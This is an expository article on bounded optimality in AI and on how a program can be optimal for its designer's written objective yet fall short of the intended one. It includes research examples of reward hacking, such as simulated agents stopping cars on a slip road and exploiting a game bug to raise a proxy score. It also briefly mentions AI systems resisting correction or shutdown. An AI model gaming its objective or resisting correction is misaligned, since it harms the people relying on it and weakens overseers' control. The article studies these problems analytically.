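# Bounded optimality as a definition of success in AI, and its dependence on the designer's objective

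## What is bounded optimality, and who decides what counts as success?

Bounded optimality is a definition of success for artificial intelligence. A system meets it by running the program that, of all those its computer can run, has the highest expected score on a measure supplied by the system's designer. The idea took shape in AI research in the mid-1980s. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave it an exact mathematical form and built a few simple systems that provably satisfy it. Their definition includes a fixed objective, and Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, later argued against building machines to pursue such objectives.

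Nearly all of the mathematics concerns how well a machine can perform if it is slow, has little memory and works in a world that keeps changing while it computes. The score used to measure its performance comes from outside the mathematics, and the 1995 paper devotes much less space to it.

### Agents, programs and machines

An agent is any physical thing that we choose to describe by what it perceives and does, without assuming that it reasons or even thinks. Its environment has a set of states, a starting state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The agent usually receives information about only part of the current state, and each such input is called a percept. A complete description of the agent's behaviour, which Russell and Subramanian call the agent function, lists the action it takes after every possible sequence of percepts.

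An engineer builds an agent function indirectly, by writing an agent program and running it on a machine. The program is the code that turns percepts into actions. The machine M, which the paper calls the "architecture", is a fixed interpreter. At each time step it executes a finite number of the program's instructions, updates the program's memory and outputs an action. If the program has not finished its work by then, the action may be to do nothing. So the same program produces different behaviour on a fast machine and on a slow one, and an action may be a response to something the agent perceived much earlier.

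Economists, philosophers and AI researchers had long measured behaviour against perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived, even if that information is incomplete. Expected utility is the average of the numbers assigned to an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. No real machine can always find the best action outside trivial environments, because the computation takes time and the situation may have changed before it finishes. An essay published by Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is of little use.

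Russell and Subramanian considered some weaker standards before proposing their own. A calculatively rational system eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. A chess program of this kind will find the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, also accounts for the time spent thinking: for each decision, the system picks the best combination of computations and action. But picking the best computations also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Herbert Simon's work on "bounded rationality" had started from the same problem, and it mainly produced designs that deliberate until they find a solution that is good enough by some preset standard. Russell and Subramanian thought this useful for describing real decision-makers but found in it no general method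 for designing one.

Their remedy was to optimize over programs, since designers control programs. Game theorists had already found a case where optimizing over programs instead of individual actions changes the result. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If unbounded players repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium. If the players are automata whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. The limit is on memory, and each player chooses an automaton once instead of choosing every move.

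### The definition, step by step

U, which the 1995 paper calls the utility function, takes a complete history of the environment's states and returns a single number. Russell and Norvig (1995), in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "performance measure" for the criteria that determine how successful an agent is. That name is less misleading, because "utility" suggests something the agent wants. U scores the environment's states and ignores the program's memory, so a program can't raise its score just by recording that it performed well.

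Next comes the value of a program. Take a program l, a machine M and an environment E. Running l on M produces some behaviour, written Agent(l, M). In E, that behaviour brings about some history of states, written effects(Agent(l, M), E). The value of the program is the score of that history:

V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

A designer seldom knows exactly which environment the agent will meet. Suppose instead that there is a set **E** of possible environments and that the designer gives each one a probability p(E). The value of the program is then its average score over the set, with each environment weighted by its probability:

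V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

Finally, let L_M stand for all the programs that M can run. The bounded-optimal program is the member of that set with the highest value:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M

"Argmax" gives the program that attains the maximum score, rather than the score itself. A task environment consists of U and an environment, or a distribution over environments. A designer who wants a bounded-optimal program therefore has to specify a machine, a range of environments with their probabilities, and a score.

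In the same notation, the perfectly rational agent is the agent function f that maximizes V(f, **E**) over all agent functions. Bounded optimality uses the same environments and score but considers only programs that M can run, so M can always run the bounded-optimal program. M usually cannot produce the perfectly rational agent function. Most agent functions cannot be implemented by any program on M, because the program has to deliver each action at the right moment. This is a much stricter condition than computability, which requires only that the answer come out eventually.

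The paper illustrates this with chess. The environment consists of tournament games against human grandmasters, U counts points, and M is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. Eight megabytes is 2²⁶ bits, so the machine can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Far fewer of them play legal chess, and of those, the one or more with the best expected result under tournament conditions are bounded-optimal. A program that searches every line to the end of the game before playing the ideal move is easy to write, but it is not bounded-optimal because it ignores the clock and loses on time. The authors were "not yet ready to announce the identity" of the winning program.

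A best program exists in this example because some member of a finite set always has the highest score. Finding that program is the hard part. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell says the way forward is to start with very restricted machines and environments and solve the problem there.

Eric Horvitz introduced the term "bounded optimality" in 1987, before the 1995 paper. His page *Bounded optimality* describes the aim as optimizing expected utility at design time, over the whole sequence of challenges that a system will face, given its hardware. He adds that different constraints on the system define different classes of bounded optimality. A bounded-optimal program is therefore the best of a particular set of alternatives, which the designer determines by choosing which parts of the system to fix and which to leave free.

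### Three rules and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian proved their results for systems much simpler than a chess program. Time is divided into episodes, and a single action ends each one. The program is a fixed sequence of decision rules. Each rule takes a certain time to run and then recommends an action. A rule's quality is the expected score from taking that action at the start of an episode. When time runs out, the machine follows the best rule that has finished.

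The paper's worked example has three rules. Rule r₁ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r₂ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r₃ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. If the deadline is fixed and known, then by Theorem 1 a bounded-optimal program consists of a single rule, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. That is r₃ with eight seconds available, r₂ with six, and r₁ with three. Running a quick rule first would not help, because the deadline cannot come early and so no provisional answer is needed.

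Now let the deadline fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds with equal probability, and let a signal announce it when it comes. Run all three rules in order. Rule r₁ finishes at 2 seconds and r₂ at 7. Rule r₃ would finish at 14, after the last possible deadline, so it never contributes. With probability 0.2 the deadline comes before any rule has finished, and the score is zero. With probability 0.5 it comes between 2 and 7 seconds, and the machine acts on r₁, for a score of 0.2. With probability 0.3 it comes later than that, and the machine acts on r₂, for a score of 0.5. The value of the program is

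0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The paper gives r₁ followed by r₂ as a bounded-optimal program for this case, which makes sense, since r₃ was adding nothing. The same arithmetic gives the values of the other candidates:

| Rules, in order | Finishing times (seconds) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | 0.16 |
| r₂ | 5 | 0.25 |
| r₃ | 7 | 0.21 |
| r₁, r₂ | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| r₁, r₃ | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
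| r₂, r₃ | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| r₁, r₂, r₃ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

So several options tie for best, including r₂ alone. Running r₁ before r₂ yields 0.2 instead of nothing if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds. It also delays r₂ by two seconds, which loses 0.3 if the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds. With a uniform deadline, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. If deadlines between 2 and 5 seconds were slightly more likely than deadlines between 5 and 7, the pair would beat r₂ alone. The rule with the highest quality does worse than either.

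The paper also covers tasks that have no deadline but carry a constant penalty for each second of thought, as when a taxi is waiting. By Theorem 2, a bounded-optimal program is again a single rule, now the one with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. In the example, every rule earns 0.1 for each second it runs. If the penalty is less than 0.1 per second, r₃ is the best of the three. If it is more, r₁ is best because it loses least. The rules and the machine are the same in both cases, and only the penalty, which is part of U, differs.

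### Where the score comes from

Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function U as external to both the agent and the environment, and write that it "defines the problem to be solved by the designer of the agent". A program may represent U explicitly, but the definition of bounded optimality does not require it to. A table of canned responses would be bounded-optimal if it scored highest on U, even though nothing in it looks like a goal.

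The utility function U includes more of the problem than one might expect. The paper treats even a deadline mainly as a constraint on U, and explains this by comparing it with a starter's pistol. Both are events at a particular moment, but they differ in how actions before and after that moment are scored. The sound of the pistol is part of the environment, while the rule about false starts is part of the scoring.

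Their main application is an automated mail sorter, a small problem that involves both deadlines and value judgements. The machine scans the postcode on a letter and sends it to a bin. Each letter is an episode, and letters arrive at irregular intervals. There are four possible outcomes: the letter goes to the right bin, the wrong bin or a bin for rejected letters, or the next letter arrives too early and the machine jams. They assign a value of 1 to the right bin and 0 to the wrong bin. Jams can be ignored because a signal announces each new letter and the machine acts on it at once. The only remaining value is that of a rejected letter, which they write as u₃.

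The value of rejecting a letter, u₃, determines which recognizers are worth considering. A rule that picks the correct bin with probability p has an expected value of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so any rule with an accuracy below u₃ is worse than rejecting the letter unread. The list of rules includes rejection, which takes no time and has quality u₃, and the construction then excludes every recognizer of lower quality. In the paper's simulation, a neural network that runs for t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), or about 59 percent for one second, 83 percent for two and 93 percent for three. If a rejected letter is worth 0.5, the one-second network is a candidate. At 0.7 it is excluded, and at 0.9 so is the two-second network. The value of a rejected letter depends on things like the cost of sorting it by hand and how long the recipient can wait for it, which a theory of computation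 cannot determine.

The score for a whole episode is a weighted sum of sorting quality, rejection rate and speed, and the designer again chooses the weights. An experiment compared the bounded-optimal sequence, built from forty networks with running times between 1 and 40 seconds, with the best single network and with two rules of thumb for choosing a network. The sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence achieved about 7 percent more utility per second on the same hardware. Its performance also hardly changed as arrival times grew more irregular, because it nearly always had a usable answer ready. A post office would get a gain of that size only if the weights matched its own costs.

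### How much of the score can stay open?

Russell and Subramanian tried to make their programs less dependent on the details of U. They defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has this property if, on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as any other program does on the original machine. They then constructed "universal" programs that each have the property for a whole family of scores.

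The construction takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and runs them one after another. With the three rules from the earlier example, this gives an empty program, then r₁, then r₁ again, then r₃. On a machine four times as fast, an answer of quality 0.2 is ready after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The sequence never does worse on this machine than r₁ followed by r₂ does on the old one, and it can be built without knowing how the deadlines are distributed.

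The scores in such a family may differ only in how they treat time, so they must all rank the external actions in the same order. Where time carries a constant penalty and no signal marks the deadline, the universal program cannot in general stop at the right point without further information. The construction therefore includes a target quality calculated from the particular score in use. A designer of mail sorters could use this construction to put off deciding how heavily to penalize a slow decision, but would still have to decide whether a doubtful letter should go to its most likely bin or to the reject bin.

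Learning a program from experience does not change the objective used to judge it. The paper considers the case where the rules and the estimates of their quality are learned, and Theorem 7 bounds the resulting loss. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within ε_q of the true value, then the finished program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2ε_q. Given enough examples, the learning procedure meets both conditions with high probability. Each example is an episode together with the utility obtained in it, so the episodes are already scored before learning starts. More examples bring the program closer to the best possible score on the designer's objective, but they provide no evidence about whether that objective was the right one.

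### "Desirable in reality"

Russell and Subramanian begin by claiming that a system that exhibits bounded optimality is "desirable in reality", and they expect little controversy over this. In their conclusion they write, more strongly, that a theorem that exhibits a bounded-optimal design "translates, by definition, into an agent whose ...".

This is partly right. A theorem about perfect rationality describes an agent that nobody can build, and a calculatively rational chess program may choose its move long after the game is over. A theorem about bounded optimality describes a program running on a particular machine, including its delays. If the designer has described the machine and the environments correctly, the program will behave as the theorem describes. The definition was a response to a gap between theory and practice in AI, and it does close that gap.

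The word "desirable" is harder to defend. By definition, the program has the highest expected U of all the programs available. Calling its behaviour desirable also requires assuming that U ranks histories as the designer, or the people affected, would rank them. The paper gives no argument for this assumption. It may have seemed too obvious to state, since on the paper's account U simply is the designer's problem. But then the claim is only that a system is desirable if it does as well as possible at what people want from it, which nobody would dispute.

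Suppose the designer of the mail sorter changes only the score, giving one point for every letter that lands in the leftmost bin, regardless of its destination. The rules now have different qualities, but Theorem 1 still holds, with the same proof, and identifies a rule that is bounded-optimal for the new score. Because the proof works for every U, it is not evidence for any particular U. If a score omits something people care about, the program that is optimal for it may do harm.

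A defender of bounded optimality could answer that all engineering standards depend on the designer's objective. A proof that a bridge will carry its rated load doesn't help if somebody rated the bridge for the wrong traffic, but the mistake is in the rating rather than the proof.

That reply is fair but incomplete. Engineers have well-tested ways of finding out what load a bridge must carry, whereas the 1995 paper takes the utility function U as given and offers no method for arriving at one. Even in the mail sorter example, the paper leaves the value of a rejected letter as a symbol and assumes only that it is no lower than the value of a misrouted one.

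Researchers who study limited computation tend to take the goal as given. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), for example, cites bounded optimality when discussing the choice of computations, but it fixes the goal, the storage capacity and the rules for counting work in each of its comparisons. Fixing the goal is sensible if the question is how much computation a task needs.

### A relation between an agent and a designer

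In *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* (1994), Jonathan Tash, then at Berkeley, had already asked who judges whether a limited machine is rational. He argued that rationality is best seen as a property of the relation between an agent and a designer, not of the agent alone.

He started from an earlier version of the same idea, published by Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991, in which the task is to design an agent that does as well as it can within the limits of its architecture. In this formulation, the agent is just an algorithm that runs in the world at a certain speed, and it is not obvious that it "chooses" anything. The designer chooses the agent from a set of possible ones, and that is the choice one can call rational or irrational. Whether an agent uses its time well also depends on how its behaviour compares, from the designer's perspective, with that of the alternatives, and not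 on whether its code contains formal rules for rational thought.

As Tash himself points out, this moves the burden of computation to the designer instead of removing it. Finding the program that plays the best possible speed chess on a given computer can be as intractable as finding the ideal strategy. If the designer's time and computing power are limited too, what would make the designer's choice rational?

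Giving an agent a higher-level part that decides which computations are worth doing does not remove the need for an outside designer. Tash considers an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which an agent has to bet on the relative sizes of products of five-digit binary numbers. The agent can guess, or it can do the multiplication, which takes effort. The higher-level part has to decide whether multiplying is worth the effort without doing the multiplication, since doing it would save nothing. So it has to work with a simplified picture of the problem, and something has to select that simplification. Another level above it would face a harder version of the same choice, so eventually a designer outside the agent has to make it.

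Bounded optimality depends on a designer only through its inputs, which are the machine, the environments with their probabilities, and U. Once these are fixed, it is a mathematical fact which programs are bounded-optimal, even if no designer knows it. A program found by luck would still qualify. Tash argues that the probabilities depend on the designer, who makes assumptions about how likely various situations are. He adds that only someone other than the designer can judge those assumptions, and that doing so requires further assumptions. The same reasoning applies to U, although his paper concentrates on computation and belief.

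He also concludes that the designer is responsible for judging whether an agent is adequate for its task, and that where the designer is a person and the agent a machine, any commitment to other people belongs most naturally to the person. An engineer who values a rejected letter at 0.5 can prove that the resulting mail sorter is the best one for that value. But someone else, such as the manager who pays for sorting by hand or the people still waiting for their letters, has to judge whether the engineer chose the right value.

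## What does a bounded-optimal program do when the objective is wrong?

A bounded-optimal program can fall short of what people want for two reasons. Its machine may be too slow or too small to run anything better, or its designer may have supplied the wrong score. The 1995 definition contains a single score, U, so it can represent only the first problem. Representing both requires two scores: the written objective, which the designer specifies, and the intended objective, which captures what the designer, or the people affected, want. Suppose for now that the intended objective also assigns a number to each history of the world, in the same units as the written one.

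For a program l on a machine M, let V_w(l) be its expected written score and V_i(l) its expected intended score. Let l_w be the program with the highest written score, which is the bounded-optimal one, and l_i the program with the highest intended score. Let V* be the intended score that a perfectly rational agent would reach if it pursued the intended objective with no limit on computation. The total shortfall of the bounded-optimal program then splits in two:

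V* − V_i(l_w) = [V* − V_i(l_i)] + [V_i(l_i) − V_i(l_w)]

Neither bracket can be negative. The first is the cost of the limited machine, and the second is the cost of the wrong objective.

Machine learning has a similar split. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) divide a trained model's shortfall into approximation error (no setting of the model's parameters matches the ideal function), estimation error (the training data are only a sample) and optimization error (training stops before it finds the best setting). They argue that all three are above zero in practice, so a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective. They treat misspecification, the gap between that objective and the developer's intent, as a further error that would remain even if the other three vanished. A bounded-optimal program has no optimization error by definition, and no estimation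 error if the designer has described the environments correctly, but it can still have the wrong objective.

### How much can a wrong objective cost?

A simple bound follows if the two objectives never differ by much. Suppose that for every program M can run, the written and intended scores differ by at most D. Then:

V_i(l_i) ≤ V_w(l_i) + D, because the scores of l_i differ by at most D

V_w(l_i) ≤ V_w(l_w), because l_w has the highest written score

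V_w(l_w) ≤ V_i(l_w) + D, because the scores of l_w differ by at most D

Together these give

V_i(l_i) − V_i(l_w) ≤ 2D

The factor of two is there because the written objective can score the better program too low and the worse one too high. For example, if two programs have intended scores of 0.6 and 0.4 and the written objective gives both 0.5, then D is 0.1, both programs are bounded-optimal, and a designer who picks the second loses 0.2. So nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the two objectives. Adding the same constant to every written score doesn't change the choice of program, so a designer may subtract any such constant before measuring D.

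Theorem 7 of the 1995 paper limits the loss from learning a program to ε + 2ε_q, which contains a term of the same form. Russell and Subramanian choose a sequence of rules using the rules' estimated qualities. These estimates may undervalue the best available sequence by up to ε_q and overvalue the chosen one by as much, which gives 2ε_q by the same three steps. More examples reduce ε_q but not D, because the examples contain only written scores.

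The bound can also weaken as the set of runnable programs grows, because D is the largest gap in that set. Adding programs can raise D but never lower it. If intended scores run from 0 to 1 and D is 0.5, the bound on the loss is 1, which is the largest loss possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. To show that D is small for the chess computer of the 1995 paper, somebody would have to show that the written score is close to the intended score for every program that fits in 8 megabytes, including programs that no person would think of writing.

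D can also be large when the designer scores each moment carefully. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal earns a large reward but then keeps the system in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the written reward also gives a twentieth of that amount for being at a stepping stone on the way, the policy with the highest average written reward stays at the stepping stone indefinitely, and the small error in that state's reward recurs at every step.

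### Does a better machine help?

Here, one machine counts as better than another if it can produce every behaviour the other can, at the same moments, and some further behaviours too. The best written score and the best intended score are then at least as high on the better machine, since each is a maximum over a larger set of behaviours. But the intended score of the bounded-optimal program, V_i(l_w), can be higher or lower on the better machine, because that program is chosen to maximize the written score.

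In this constructed example, a longer deadline lowers the intended score. It uses the three rules from the 1995 paper, of which r₃ is the best and the slowest, and assumes that their written and intended qualities agree. A fourth rule, r₄, has a written quality of 0.9, an intended quality of −1 and a running time of 9 seconds. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, r₄ cannot finish, so the bounded-optimal program is r₃, which takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7 on both measures. With a deadline of 10 seconds, the bounded-optimal program is r₄, by Theorem 1. The written score rises to 0.9 and the intended score drops to −1. With the 8-second deadline, a machine that runs 25 percent faster would have the same effect.

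When the deadline is uncertain, bounded-optimal programs can differ in their intended scores. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the best written score on the original machine is still 0.25, since r₄ finishes too late to be worth running. Doubling the machine's speed raises the best written score to 0.495. Four programs achieve it, all of which end with r₄. The intended score is −0.55 if r₄ runs alone, but 0.115 if r₃ runs first, because the machine often has to act before r₄ has finished. Both programs are bounded-optimal because they achieve the best written score.

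In a second constructed example, which also uses the mail sorter, more computation removes the harm. Rejecting a letter is worth 0.1 on both measures. The designer assigns a misrouted letter a value of 0, but its true value is −5, perhaps because the letters contain medical results. A network with accuracy p still has a written score of p, but its intended score is p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5. Routing therefore beats rejection under the written objective once p exceeds 0.1, but under the intended objective only once p exceeds 0.85. The accuracy curve from the 1995 simulation, 1 − e^(−0.9t), reaches 0.85 after about 2.1 seconds.

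Suppose letters arrive at a fixed, known interval, so the sorter always uses the slowest network that finishes in time:

| Time per letter | Accuracy | Written score of routing | Intended score of routing | Loss compared with rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 59% | 0.59 | −1.44 | 1.54 |
| 2 seconds | 83% | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 seconds | 93% | 0.93 | 0.60 | none |

The designer makes the same mistake about misrouted letters in every row, but a better network misroutes fewer of them. The 2D bound does not reflect this improvement. A sorter with three seconds per letter can still run the one-second network, whose scores differ by about 2, so D stays large while the actual loss falls to zero.

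In the mail sorter example, the objectives assign different values to errors that a more capable program avoids, whereas in the r₄ example they assign different values to something that only a more capable program can do.

### Sudden drops in simulated agents

Early experiments produced cases of both kinds. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour so that it collects more of a numerical reward, on four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these tasks and paired each with a "true" reward used only for evaluation. Four of the faulty rewards put the wrong weights on the right considerations. Another four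 replaced one measure with another or left something out, and the last measured traffic speed only near a merge.

They then varied optimization power, meaning the effective range of policies an agent can search, which is close to the set of programs a machine can run. They did this mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agent's neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a particular size, which they called a phase transition.

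One of the abrupt drops occurred where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favoured short average journeys, while the written reward favoured high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge with only a slight slowing of the traffic. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because the stopped cars never arrived. In the epidemic task, a larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The written reward left out the political damage from restricting people before they could see any sign of infection.

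In Riverraid, by contrast, greater capability sometimes improved both the written reward and the true one. One written reward encouraged the plane to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

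The definition of bounded optimality suggests one reason why a drop can be sudden. As the set of programs grows, the best one changes only when a new program has a higher written score, and that program may behave quite differently from the old one. In the example with r₄, a designer who watched only the written score would see it improve from 0.7 to 0.9 at the switch. Nobody has shown that the trained networks were bounded-optimal, so this explanation may be wrong for them. Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote faulty objectives, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real objectives fail. The experiments do show that a better search can lower the intended reward even when the two rewards are strongly correlated, as they were in most of these tasks.

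### Objectives that leave something out

Under some conditions, the intended score must eventually fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with L attributes, where a person wants more of each one. Resources are limited, so a function C, which increases with every attribute, must not rise above zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy, their name for the written objective, that increases with some of the attributes but ignores at least one. The robot changes the world gradually and in the long run pushes the proxy as high as the resources allow.

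Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy. This alone does not make the result bad, since the lowest possible value might be quite acceptable.

The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u to the person must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Any incomplete proxy then brings the person's utility down to any given u or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails for some u, the guarantee fails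 for some proxy. Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition. If utility and resource use are sums over the attributes, it holds when the benefit of each further unit, relative to the resources it uses, never increases and tends to zero, and every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

How much the designer loses depends heavily on how bad the attributes can get, as the paper's illustration shows. A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer values their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the written objective includes only revenue and engagement, maximizing it gives about 7.07 to each of those two and zero to the others, for a total of about 14.1. The designer loses about 5.9, and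 the loss could be unlimited only if attributes could get worse without limit.

The model contains no machine M. Instead, it includes the assumption that the robot eventually optimizes the proxy completely. A bounded-optimal program on a small computer might optimize the proxy only partially, and in the recommendation example utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The theorem does not give the amount of computation beyond which utility starts to fall.

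Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up avoid the loss if the person's preferences and the resource constraint have suitably smooth, curved shapes. In one, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its present value, and the proxy is the person's own utility function with those values filled in, so any gain on the proxy is an equal gain for the person. This is difficult because the robot must leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

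Another remedy lets the person replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first interval ends. The person's safest choice is to switch that robot off immediately. The analysis therefore assumes an efficient robot, which sacrifices an omitted attribute only to gain something on the proxy. The person includes in the proxy the attributes that currently give the most benefit for the resources they use. Every improvement in the proxy is then an improvement for the person, as long as the robot stays close enough to the starting point. If the robot moves slowly enough between updates, the person can repeat this step until the leading attributes give equal benefit for the resources they use.

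In the recommendation example, the attributes at the lowest levels at any moment are the most valuable. If revenue and engagement start low, the designer is right to put them in the proxy at first, but it is a mistake to keep them there after they have overtaken diversity and well-being.

Combining both remedies gives the strongest result. If the robot holds the omitted attributes fixed, and the person puts the most and least valuable attributes into the proxy at each update, the process converges to the best state available. In terms of the 2D bound, the robot stays where the written and intended objectives agree, and the person rewrites the objective before the robot leaves that region. This requires a person who knows at every update which attributes matter most, and a robot that does not obstruct the updates.

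### Objectives that are almost right

A written objective might mention everything that matters and still be wrong about how much each thing matters. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) analyse this case and two others in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They credit the philosopher Neth with raising this limitation of the model in 2026. They ask whether an objective can pass a test of similarity to human values and still lead to a terrible outcome as the power to optimize it grows without limit.

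If every attribute appears in the written objective, optimization at least leads to a state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. But some of these states may be poor. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, some objective of this kind drives human value down to a level η or lower exactly when one of these states is worth η or less. Their example is a restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the objective weights meals heavily enough, the system serves as many as possible and gives up satisfaction altogether.

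Their other two cases concern objectives that match human values almost everywhere. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, an objective that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic. In their example, a system controls the switches at a junction with two trains. People value the four possible switch positions at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. An objective that matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash is right about 75 percent of the states, and the system that optimizes it crashes the trains. In a continuous and bounded world, some catastrophic objective can pass any test that requires only close agreement with human values on most states, however strict the test is. The proof constructs such an objective by adding a very narrow spike to the human values at the worst state.

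These results explain why the 2D bound requires agreement on every program, not just on average. In the railway example, D is 1, the whole range of the scale. The results do not show that catastrophe is likely. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the objective with the spike is "not particularly natural" and that they prove only that such objectives exist. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. A limited machine might also have no program that can find or reach the spike.

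How often the highest-scoring programs have a large gap (the written score minus the intended score) depends partly on how common extreme gaps and extreme intended scores are. Maier and colleagues discuss this using theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. If we select only programs whose written score is in the top fraction α, a program can qualify because its intended score is very high or because its gap is very large. When extreme intended scores are more common than extreme gaps, stricter selection (a smaller α) remains useful. As extreme gaps become relatively more common, the correlation between the two scores within the selected group falls to zero and then turns negative. In the worst case, the expected intended score falls without limit as α shrinks. The safest case is a gap that never exceeds D, because a written score of s then guarantees an intended score of at least s − D.

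The mathematicians proved these results for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues go further and argue that the harmful case is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the written objective leaves unconstrained. They give no proof, and the mail sorter shows that a discrepancy can also shrink as a system improves. They are right that nobody can check in advance whether the harmful case applies, since checking would require a formal statement of the intended objective. Their argument for limiting optimization therefore depends heavily on a separate claim, that a capable system with the wrong goal would resist correction and make the damage irreversible. If that claim is true, a modest probability of the harmful case would justify a limit.

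### Would limiting the machine help?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information a designer would have to supply to make unlimited optimization safe. They score only outcomes, as the 1995 paper does. Their agent knows its environment and always picks the policy that scores highest on the written objective. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†. A policy chosen with no information stays above V† because its results are harmless, as when a robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there. Optimizing an objective unrelated to human values gives results below V†, since a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.

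Their first theorem states that a written objective that avoids catastrophe must contain at least this many bits of information about the intended one:

(1/p) × d(V†, q)

Here p is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The number q is slightly above the average result of optimizing an unrelated objective. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, which measures how different their probabilities are. The factor 1/p appears because many safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify enough safe outcomes to provide alternatives.

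If V† is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then d is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a manageable size. The formula uses the number of bits needed to single out an acceptable outcome, which is small unless acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Marklund and colleagues instead reason from the number of bits needed to describe a single outcome, which might be terabytes, and so estimate millions or billions of terabytes for a system that maintains a company's software. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value but keeps the groups independent. Human preferences have more structure than that, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future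 work.

Marklund and colleagues' result about limited capability is more encouraging. They add a penalty for moving away from a harmless baseline policy, and a parameter λ sets how strongly the agent pursues the written objective despite the penalty. However few bits the designer can supply, some written objective and some value of λ give a better expected result than the baseline. This holds if there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and if the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true value. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that such an objective and λ exist, but it does not identify the right λ for an objective the designer has already written. Finding that value would again require knowledge of the intended objective.

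The definition of bounded optimality contains no penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, so it has no counterpart to λ. A designer who wants weaker optimization has to restrict the machine or the set of permitted programs, or change the score.

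## Should the program's own goal be the designer's objective?

Bounded optimality ranks programs by what they do. Russell and Subramanian treat U as the designer's objective, so the best program may contain a different goal or no goal at all. Many AI programs contain a reward signal that they use to plan or learn. On a limited machine, a program whose internal reward differs from the designer's objective can score higher on that objective than one whose reward copies it. This can happen even if the written objective is exactly what the designer intends, so we will assume for now that it is.

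### The optimal reward problem

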